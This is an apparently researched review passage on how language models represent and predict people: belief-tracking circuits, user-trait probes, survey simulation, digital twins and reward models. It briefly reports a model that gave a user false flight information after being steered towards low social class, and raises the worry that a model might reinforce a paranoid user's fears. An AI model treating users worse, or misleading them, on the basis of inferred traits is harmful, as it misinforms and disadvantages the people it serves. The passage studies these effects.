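Neuroscientists have used the same contrast between beliefs and photographs to argue that people have mechanisms specifically for thinking about minds. The right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, responds substantially more to stories about false beliefs than to matching stories about out-of-date photographs, maps or signs. Sahin and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which activity in this area reflected what another person believed, but not whether the belief was true. The divergence heads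 in Qwen show nearly the opposite pattern, because their outputs signal that something is out of date but contain little information about its content.

This looks like a real difference between people and these models, but brain imaging compares how strongly a region responds, while patching measures how a component affects the model's answer. A person could have a specialised region and still rely on general memory and reasoning for much of the task. Some researchers have also questioned whether the photograph stories are a fair control, since they may make different demands on working memory. Sahin and colleagues did not rule out belief-specific circuits elsewhere in the model.

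### What shared machinery implies

Working out where Alice will go requires keeping her version of events separate from the real one. A method that does this correctly is no worse for also working on lists, so the Python result doesn't show that the model lacks a theory of mind. The case for theory of mind is weaker if the term is reserved for a particular computation, such as inverse planning, because the circuit derives Alice's beliefs from what she saw and does not infer her beliefs or goals from what she does.

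If belief tracking relies on general machinery, it may improve as models get better at programming and at following long texts, without any special training in social reasoning. *Mechanist* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that attention heads involved in reasoning about beliefs appear gradually as small models called Pythia learn to predict text. Adjusting those heads improved belief reasoning by 15.3% in the smallest model and 3.5% in the largest. None of these experiments tested whether training a model on code improves its belief tracking.

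The same finding also suggests where progress might stop. In all three of Sahin and colleagues' tasks, the prompt contains the out-of-date value, and the model only has to choose it over the newer one. Suppose the brother in the letter example believes that his sister missed the funeral because she didn't care. A model would have to infer that belief from what it knows about families and grief. A mechanism that chooses between an old value and a new one would not supply it, because the belief is not an old fact that later changed. What he wants from her is even further from what the experiments covered, since they did not test desires, intentions, values, or beliefs about other people's beliefs.

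The models are also far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. A reasoning model can first write out who saw what, so it may depend less on finding the right belief in a single pass.

### What models represent about their users

An assistant has to infer what a user is like from what the user writes. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal representation of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, level of education or social class, then trained probes to recover these traits. The best probes were between 94% and 98% accurate.

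Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that those scores for user traits can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user internally. Garg trained a classifier only on short sequences of words from the same conversations, and it was 92% to 98% accurate. Language models had written the conversations to reveal the traits, so the wording was enough to identify them. A probe can show that a model has inferred something only if it is clearly more accurate than a classifier that uses the text alone. Some probes meet this standard. For example, in tests of whether Spanish–English translations were correct, published probes reached 97%, while a text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers did no better than chance.

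Chen and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. They steered the model towards one user trait or its opposite while it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, then asked GPT-4 which answer went with which trait. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the trait. Some effects were less benign. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after steering towards low social class it said there were no direct flights. So the model contains internal directions that affect how it treats people, although steering along them can't show that it would have formed the same view of a user without steering.

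The researchers also had 19 people use a chatbot with a dashboard showing the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women, but the sample is too small and too highly educated to support strong conclusions about that gap. When a reading was wrong, the chatbot often behaved as if it were right. For example, the dashboard showed one man as female when he had not mentioned his gender, and the chatbot suggested dresses.

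Later work has moved beyond demographic traits. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that turn a model's activations into a description of what it has inferred about the user. These descriptions were more accurate than the model's own answers to direct questions, and they predicted how its behaviour would change when the researchers edited its internal state. The researchers worry, among other things, that a model could infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears.

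Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a much larger system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. Claude reuses the same two whether the speaker is the user or the assistant, so here too the representations seem to be general rather than reserved for the user. Representing the letter-writer's sadness in this way gives an assistant only part of what it needs, because she could feel the same sadness whether she wanted her brother back or wanted to sell the house and never hear from him again.

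## Predicting what groups and individuals will answer or choose

Researchers check a model's predictions of how real people will answer a survey or behave in an experiment against what those people actually say or do, whereas the right answer to a story about Sally is set by the researcher who wrote it. They test predictions for both groups and individuals, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. A charity that wants to know which of two appeals will raise more money needs only a fair idea of the average donor, while an assistant editing one woman's letter has to account for how she differs from the average.

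### Forecasting the results of experiments

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested how accurately GPT-4 predicts the responses of groups. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 received descriptions of hypothetical Americans and the material that the real participants had seen, and estimated how each hypothetical person would respond. The researchers calculated each predicted effect as the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions, then compared it with the real effect.

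The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier working paper by Hewitt and Ashokkumar (2024), which used a slightly different set of 476 effects, found a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 was not just reproducing published results. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for unpublished studies and for several open-weight models.

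Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4's estimates were about twice the real effects, according to Steve Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study. This error doesn't matter for choosing the best of several messages, but it does for planning an experiment, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A researcher who relied on doubled estimates would recruit about a quarter of the people required.

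The model's predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Pooled expert forecasters had comparable correlations, so these effects may be harder for anyone to predict. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone. Each must therefore have contained information the other lacked. Accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, with some differences in favour of white and Republican samples. The 70 experiments in the main archive were all text-based surveys of Americans, so the high correlations may not hold for other countries or for behaviour outside surveys.

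### Centaur and its critics

GPT-4 had no special training for this work. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama, an open language model, on over 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. It also improved predictions for participants and experiments that were not in its training data.

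Researchers score such predictions by negative log-likelihood. This is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people actually made, so lower scores are better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69. In the two-step task, a learning game in which the chances of reward keep changing, Centaur scored 0.51, according to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026). This is equivalent to giving a probability of about 60% to each choice the person made, compared with 50% for guessing. People are partly unpredictable in this game, so perhaps no model could do much better.

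Critics object that Centaur relies on patterns in a participant's earlier choices. Many people repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after a loss, so a model that has learned such habits can often predict the next choice without understanding the task. Critics also argue that when new instructions tell participants to do something else, Centaur continues to predict the usual choices, even though people will change what they do.

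Some of Binz and colleagues' results bear on the first objection. They had Centaur play the two-step task by itself, with no human choices to copy. People in this task either plan ahead, using what they know about where each choice leads, or repeat whatever was rewarded, and many do some of both. Centaur's runs reproduced the human mixture of planners, repeaters and players in between. Copying one participant's habits can't explain this result, although Centaur could have learned from its training data how people typically play. The result doesn't address the second objection, which is more serious for anyone who wants to predict behaviour in new situations, because in an experiment the instructions are often what makes a situation new.

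Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, makes the different criticism that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. The 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but the version published in 2025 tempered this claim. Pirolli's criticism matters a great deal to psychologists who want to explain how people choose, but less to someone who only wants accurate predictions, provided that the predictions remain accurate when the task changes.

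### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tried to predict the answers of particular individuals. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life, work, family and views on current issues. The researchers put each person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to imitate that person. These "generative agents" answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games. The participants completed the same tasks, then repeated them two weeks later.

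In the second round, participants repeated their first-round answers to 81.25% of the survey questions, while the agents matched 68.85% of participants' answers. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.85, hence the widely quoted claim that the agents are 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same measure.

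The 85% is easy to misread because a predictor that knows nothing about a person can also score well. In a later revision of the study, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions, and added simple baselines. The last column below shows each result divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to own consistency |
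|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant's own answers at the other session | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%. The interview closes half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, and adding the survey answers brings this to two-thirds. The result is less impressive than 85% sounds, but information about the individual does improve the predictions. Some of the improvement also required inference, since the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

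The agents did worse at predicting choices with money at stake. In the economic games, participants decided how much to share with, entrust to or contribute to others. On a scale from 0 to 1, always predicting a game's average choice would give a mean error of 0.28. The five kinds of simulation had errors of 0.27 to 0.29, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the agents' errors to hyper-rationality, a tendency to choose whatever would earn the most. Giving the agents more information about each player did not reduce this tendency, which resembles the error that Liu and colleagues found with gambles.

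Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, although they had designed the study and collected the data before then. They have not released the interviews, which limits how thoroughly others can check the results.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that imitates a specific person using extensive data about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the idea. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which over 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions, including on their personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. The researchers invited these people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and predicted their responses on 164 new outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article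 or apply for a certain job.

Peng and colleagues scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation, calculated separately for each outcome, measures whether people with higher answers tend to have twins with higher answers.

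| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by just 0.014 over knowing nothing about the person, and the difference between 500 answers and 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The correlation improved more, but remained low. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (The model that knew nothing about anyone scored above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

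Switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve results overall. The best version, GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off, reached 0.23. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur is based on an older Llama model or because of the format of the prompts.

The twins' errors were also systematic. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly when people did not, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. One result suggests that they sometimes recall published psychology findings instead of predicting what people will do. People tend to stay with a preselected option (the default effect). The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic published experiment, but not at all in a new one that Peng and colleagues had designed.

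Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data. They similarly found that digital twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study would need.

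### Splitting an answer into its parts

Agents that are 85% as accurate as the people they imitate seem to contradict twins with a correlation of 0.2. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reconcile the two findings by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person's general tendency + person's reaction to this question + noise.

The item mean is the average answer to the question. The general tendency is how far this person's answers lie above or below other people's on average across all questions. For example, some people agree with almost everything. The reaction is the rest of the stable difference between this person and others on this question. Noise is whatever would change if the same person answered again.

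Suppose the woman with the letter rates four statements from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Item mean | General tendency | Her reaction | Noise | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings should help each other in a crisis | 88 | +4 | +2 | −4 | 90 |
| I would take a financial loss to avoid a family quarrel | 40 | +4 | +18 | +6 | 68 |
| A family home is an asset like any other | 30 | +4 | −22 | +4 | 16 |
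| Funerals should be small | 50 | +4 | +2 | −6 | 50 |

A predictor with no information about her that always gives the item mean would answer 88, 40, 30 and 50. Its errors are 2, 28, 14 and 0, an average of 11, so its accuracy on a 100-point scale is 89. Its predictions also have a correlation of 0.83 with her answers, because she mostly agrees with the statements that most people agree with. Both scores are high even though the two large errors are about the house and the family quarrel, which an assistant would most need to know about.

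A perfect predictor would account for everything in the table except the noise. Its errors would be 4, 6, 4 and 6, for an accuracy of 95. Information about her can therefore raise accuracy on this measure by at most six points.

Suppose her brother also takes the survey and rates the statement about a family quarrel at 20. The item-mean predictor predicts 40 for him as well. Because it makes the same prediction for everyone, it can't rank people on any question. Peng and colleagues calculated their correlations across people for each question, so knowing the item means could not raise them. Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each person, where knowing the item means helps a lot.

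To measure how well a model predicts differences between individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each item (the item mean) from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. The squared correlation between the two remainders is the share of the variance in people's deviations from the average that the model predicts. They calculated this share for four public datasets, along with the ordinary accuracy of the model and of the item mean. SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments, and ANES is a political survey.

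| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-twin studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean predicted better than the models in all four. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, which never saw the other participants' answers to the same question that the item mean was based on. The last column is more important. The small amount of information about individuals that it shows is real, because the 4.4% fell to almost nothing when Ahn and colleagues gave each participant in the digital-twin studies someone else's predictions.

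Twin-2K-500 reported that its twins were about 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins scored 89% and the item mean scored 93%. They also reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated people. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported the item mean's accuracy.

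### How much of a person is predictable

Noise in people's answers explains only part of the model's low fidelity to individuals. Twin-2K-500 asked some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the average was stable over that time. That is the most any predictor could explain, and the model explained 5.3%.

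Reactions to particular questions make up 54.8 of the stable part's 61.2 percentage points, and people's general tendencies make up the other 6.4. The model recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the question-specific reactions. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of those reactions, not all of them, because the earlier answers contained noise too.

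Describing a person in more detail improved predictions slightly. In the digital-twin studies, the model predicted 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographic facts, and 4.4% with the full record.

Fine-tuning on human answers made individual predictions worse in both cases that Ahn and colleagues could examine. In the digital-twin studies, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers lowered its recovery of question-specific reactions from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance. For a smaller model tested on Twin-2K-500, recovery fell from 5.7 to 0.5. Both models also became less accurate at predicting the average answer to each question.

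Fine-tuning looks more successful in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues. They trained models on the 2.9 million responses in the SocSci210 data, and their best model matched the distribution of answers in completely unseen studies 36% better. But a model can match a distribution without predicting who gave which answer. When Ahn and colleagues tested two of these models on individuals, the better one predicted 3.7% of the variance in individuals' deviations for the studies used in training, but only 1.8% for new studies, the same as an ordinary GPT-4o-mini.

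Fine-tuning can still work when the training closely resembles the test. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on their participants' interviews and survey answers, including examples of the personality test it had to predict. Its predictions of personality traits correlated at 0.84 with the participants' own scores, close to the 0.86 that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved without such training.

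### Why simulated people are too much alike

Simulated answers usually vary less than real ones. In the digital-twin studies, the twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the predictions was typically 63% of the human standard deviation in those studies, 58% in Twin-2K-500 and 49% in SocSci210. It roughly matched the human figure only in ANES.

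Peng and colleagues suggest that a language model makes an initial prediction of how a person would answer and adjusts it too little for the individual. Their twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own, and closer still to those of a model given only demographic facts. Two women of the same age, income and political party would therefore tend to get similar twins, however differently they had answered the 500 questions.

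Whether a narrow spread is an error depends on what the predictions are for. Suppose people's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 20 points. A forecaster whose predictions correlate at only 0.2 with those answers has little basis for guessing who is unusual, so it should stay close to the average. Its squared error would be smallest if its predictions had a standard deviation of 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. At 63% of the human spread, the twins' predictions would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. They vary too little to represent a population, but too much for predictions that correlate so weakly with individuals' answers. This helps explain why the item mean, which is the same for everyone, is more accurate.

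It also explains how fine-tuning could make a simulated population more realistically diverse but make predictions about individuals worse. In the digital-twin studies, fine-tuning raised the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model predicted individual reactions less well and more often assigned unusual answers to the wrong people.

A narrow spread can also make experimental effects look too large, because researchers often express an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Park and colleagues compared simulated and real effects in five experiments. Simulations from demographic facts overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and simulations from interviews and surveys by 4.9. On the General Social Survey, the spread of simulated answers was 70% of the human spread with demographic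 facts and 87% with interviews and surveys. A spread of 70% would inflate *d* by a factor of only about 1.4, so unless the spread was far narrower in the experiments, the models must also have exaggerated the differences between the groups. GPT-4's twofold error in the much larger *Nature* archive is probably a better guide to the usual size of the problem than these five experiments.

### When the relevant facts are missing

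The low scores for individuals have two possible causes. The model may fail to use what it has read about a person, or the record may contain nothing relevant. A personality test and some puzzles about gambles reveal very little about whether a woman would sell her father's house to her brother at a loss. Getting this wrong doesn't show that a model understands people poorly, since a wise friend with the same record might do no better.

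Ahn and colleagues estimated how much useful information the records contain using ridge regression, a simple statistical method that predicts an answer as a weighted sum of the facts in the record. It penalizes large weights to keep the formula from fitting chance patterns in the data. For each question, they fitted a separate formula to some of the participants and tested it on others. The formulas predicted 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the digital-twin studies, compared with 4.4% for the language model, and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the language model.

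The records therefore contained at least two to three times as much usable information as the language models extracted. But the regression was trained on hundreds of other people's records and their answers to the same question, so it could learn which facts mattered, whereas the language model had only its general knowledge to go on. Ahn and colleagues therefore present the regression as a measure of the information in the records, not as a competing method. Even the regression reached only a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable in Twin-2K-500. The rest may be missing from the records or depend on combinations of facts that a weighted sum can't capture.

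Results for different kinds of question suggest that the model predicts better when a participant's records are relevant to the question. Ten of the Twin-2K-500 questions asked whether participants supported particular policies, and the records included their political party and ideology. On these, the model recovered question-specific reactions that accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance, out of about 56 that were stable. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4 points out of about 50. People's reactions were almost as stable on those questions, so noise can't explain the difference. Ahn and colleagues do not conclude that the records lacked the necessary facts, because the model might have had them and failed to use them.

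This helps make sense of the revised results from Park and colleagues, whose simulations beat the most common answer by a wide margin, whereas none of the models in Ahn and colleagues' four datasets beat the item mean. Park and colleagues' participants had talked for two hours about their work, families, religion and politics, which are also the subjects of the General Social Survey. In the best-performing version, the model was also given the participant's answers to other questions from the same survey. With all this information, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the participant on 73% of questions and with a simulation given no information about the participant on 64%. With only demographic facts, it agreed with the participant on 61% and with that simulation on 75%. The newer model may explain some of the difference between the studies. They are only loosely comparable, because Park and colleagues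 counted exact matches and did not calculate the share of variance in deviations that their simulations predicted.

An assistant could ask for the relevant facts, but the couples Eyal and colleagues studied improved only on the statements they had discussed. The 58% recovered using participants' earlier answers also applies only to questions they had already answered. The woman may never have told anyone what she would give up to make peace with her brother, in which case the assistant would have no earlier answer to consult.

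## Inferring a person's preferences and values from their choices

An assistant may have a record of which drafts a woman kept and which suggestions she rejected, even if she has never told anyone what she would give up to make peace with her brother. Developers collect the same kind of evidence on a large scale when they ask raters which of two answers is better. Predicting the next choice from such a record is hard, and working out the value behind the choices is harder because several values usually fit the same record.

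### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

This is the noisy-rationality rule from inverse planning, applied to two options. Suppose a reward model gives a crisp version of the letter a score of 2 and a version that keeps the apology a score of 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that a rater will pick the crisp version. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the crisp version. If the rater picks the version with the apology, the penalty is 1.31 and training narrows the gap between the scores. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores move towards values that make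 the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The model gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is choosing. Suppose 70 of 100 raters always prefer the crisp letter and 30 always prefer the apology. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(70/30), or 0.85. The model would learn the same gap if all 100 raters were undecided and each picked the crisp letter 70% of the time, so the scores can't show whether raters disagree with each other or are individually undecided. Training an assistant to earn high scores then encourages it to write crisp letters for everyone, including the 30 people who always prefer the apology. If the raters split evenly, the two letters get nearly equal scores, which don't reflect either group's preference.

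One remedy is to give each person their own weights on a shared set of scores. Suppose the crisp letter scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and the letter with the apology scores 0.5 and 2. Someone who weights brevity at 0.8 and warmth at 0.2 would give the crisp letter a total of 1.6 and the other 0.8. Someone with the reverse weights would give them 0.4 and 1.7. Estimating the weights is hard because each person provides very little data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) notes that users in PRISM, a collection of feedback from real people, average fewer than six conversations each. The paper's method treats a person's tastes as a range of possibilities instead of a single estimate, and it predicted choices better than earlier methods on three benchmarks.

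A simpler remedy is to put a person's past choices in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models learn anything about the person's tastes from such a record. They swapped its "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes, and 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. Some predictions should have stayed the same, since people with opposite tastes may still agree that one answer is better. But the models were clearly using the record, because including it raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn shortcuts, such as the topics a person has asked about, and miss which answers the person preferred.

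### How far people agree

Disagreement between raters limits how well any model can predict their judgments. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used expert comparisons of 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for a model trained on these judgments. The paper's own model reached 65.7%.

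The true limit on a model's accuracy could be somewhat higher. Suppose 83% of experts favoured the same report in every pair. Two experts would then agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always named the more popular report would match any one expert 83% of the time. If the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no model could match an expert more than 71.4% of the time.

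Much of the disagreement between annotators is about whether either answer is better. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compares the verdicts of five annotators on 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. They agreed fairly well when both picked a winner. A system that records only which answer an annotator clicked cannot distinguish a near-tie from a strong preference.

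Reward models predict human preferences best where an answer can be plainly wrong. In *DualEval* (2026), which excludes ties, a proprietary reward model picked the answer people preferred in 87.5% of mathematics pairs but only about 74% of pairs in coding and in general conversation. A public model scored 71% in mathematics, 57% in coding and 60% in general conversation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models' scores correlate less with human ratings on the items that annotators disagree about most. For one small Llama model, the correlation fell from 0.43 on all 500 items to 0.25 on the most disputed 60%. Part of that fall may be a statistical effect, because items that divide people tend to have similar average ratings, which leaves less variation to predict.

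### Tests of personal preference

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular person. Its 2,830 questions come from a dataset that also contains each user's past posts and a list of what that user needed the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those needs and another designed to avoid them. Human annotators rated both answers highly for accuracy and relevance, but gave the second about 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs. The table shows how often some of the models picked the first answer, where guessing would score 50%.

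| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion parameters | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

No model scored above 76% in any domain, and larger models were not reliably better. But these scores don't measure how well a model uses information about a person, because the models saw only the question and the two answers. They beat guessing because many of the users' needs were ones almost anyone would have. When Ma and colleagues added the user's past posts to the prompt, standard reward models did worse. Performance recovered, and often improved, when a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely needs.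 With the true list of needs, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time. The models could therefore judge answers against a person's stated needs, but had trouble inferring those needs.

Style may explain some of the success too. A simple classifier given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" in each answer was right 61% to 65% of the time, not far below several of the reward models. Training on pairs from the benchmark itself gave it an advantage.

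In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used language models to extract facts about users from real conversations with chatbots. Three paid annotators then judged which facts should affect the answer to a new question. The annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant, whereas the models chose 40% to 60%. For example, an untrained Qwen model judged that a user's creativity should change the explanation of the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

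The annotators then compared ordinary answers with answers personalised using the facts they had considered relevant. They rated 55% of the personalised answers as no better than the ordinary ones. Reward models trained on these ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with them. For language models acting as judges, the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.38, with GPT-5.4 at 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.36. Every judge overestimated how much personalisation helped. Some of the open models favoured answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but the annotators hardly cared about this.

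These correlations are better than they look, because the annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another. A fourth annotator who agreed with the others to the same extent would have a correlation of roughly 0.44 with the average of the three, so the best judges were a little less accurate than another annotator would have been. None of the annotators was the user, so nobody knows how well the ratings match what the users would have preferred.

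The two studies used real people's questions or conversations but not those people's choices between answers, although PRISM does contain such choices. Other benchmarks simulate the users. In PersonalLLM, one of the three benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used, a setting controls how much the simulated users' tastes differ. Simulated users are inexpensive and their preferences are known, but those preferences may be unrealistically easy to infer. Annotators objected to an additional 22% of the facts that a model extracted from real conversations, compared with those extracted from three sets of synthetic ones. The most common fault was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French.

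### Values and features that coincide

Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants to make informed decisions or that the patient likes family doctors. Both conclusions fit every choice so far, but they lead to different recommendations when the patient needs a specialist. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on this problem.

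The researchers took 11 values from moral philosophy and psychology, including honesty, justice, avoiding harm and respect for tradition. They combined these with superficial features of an AI agent, such as whether it uses formal or informal forms of address. A language model proposed the features, and the researchers kept 20 that people rated as shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable. In the examples, an invented user always chooses the agent with a particular value and feature over an agent with a different value and the opposite feature. In the test question, the features are swapped, so the model being tested has to follow either the value or the feature.

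In one item, a user is choosing an AI agent for legal work.

| | One agent | The other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four examples | Avoids harm and gives frequent updates (the user's choice every time) | Corrects past errors and gives few updates |
| Test question | Avoids harm and gives few updates | Corrects errors and gives frequent updates |

A model that infers that the user cares about avoiding harm should predict the first agent in the test question, and one that infers that the user likes updates should predict the second. Predictions from nine models in the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families matched the value in 30% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual models ranged from 23% to 40%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Results for individual values ranged from well below 30% to 51% for tradition.

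When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which value a user preferred, the models picked the matching agent 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. The models therefore understood the values, and their low score could reflect how they read ambiguous evidence by default. Both explanations of the user's choices fit every example, so forty examples are no more help than four in telling which is right, and the models' scores hardly changed with the number of examples. This is a small instance of the unidentifiability result. A model can only guess from what usually drives such choices, and wanting regular updates is an ordinary reason to choose a legal assistant.

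A default reading is at most part of the explanation. The researchers also told models to go by the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences. That settled which kind of explanation to use, but the average rose only to 33%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without this instruction lowered the average to 25%, and the explanations often focused on the superficial feature. The models seem to have had trouble identifying the relevant value from the examples, although they could apply it when told what it was. The researchers did not report a test that combined the instruction with reasoning, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

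The wording of some items may also have misled the models. In the legal item, the examples describe the harm-avoiding agent as one that prevents mistakes before they happen. In the test question, the agent that is supposed to correct past errors looks for "potential communication errors" and resolves them. Someone who correctly understood the user could reasonably choose that agent.

Participants rated which features were shallow, predicted choices when told the user's value, and matched agents to descriptions, but they never had to infer the user's value from a list of choices. The 50% benchmark is therefore only the score for guessing, not a measure of human performance. People given that task might also have picked the more visible feature. A sensible assistant would ask the user or look for an agent that both avoids harm and gives frequent updates.

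### What people find right and wrong

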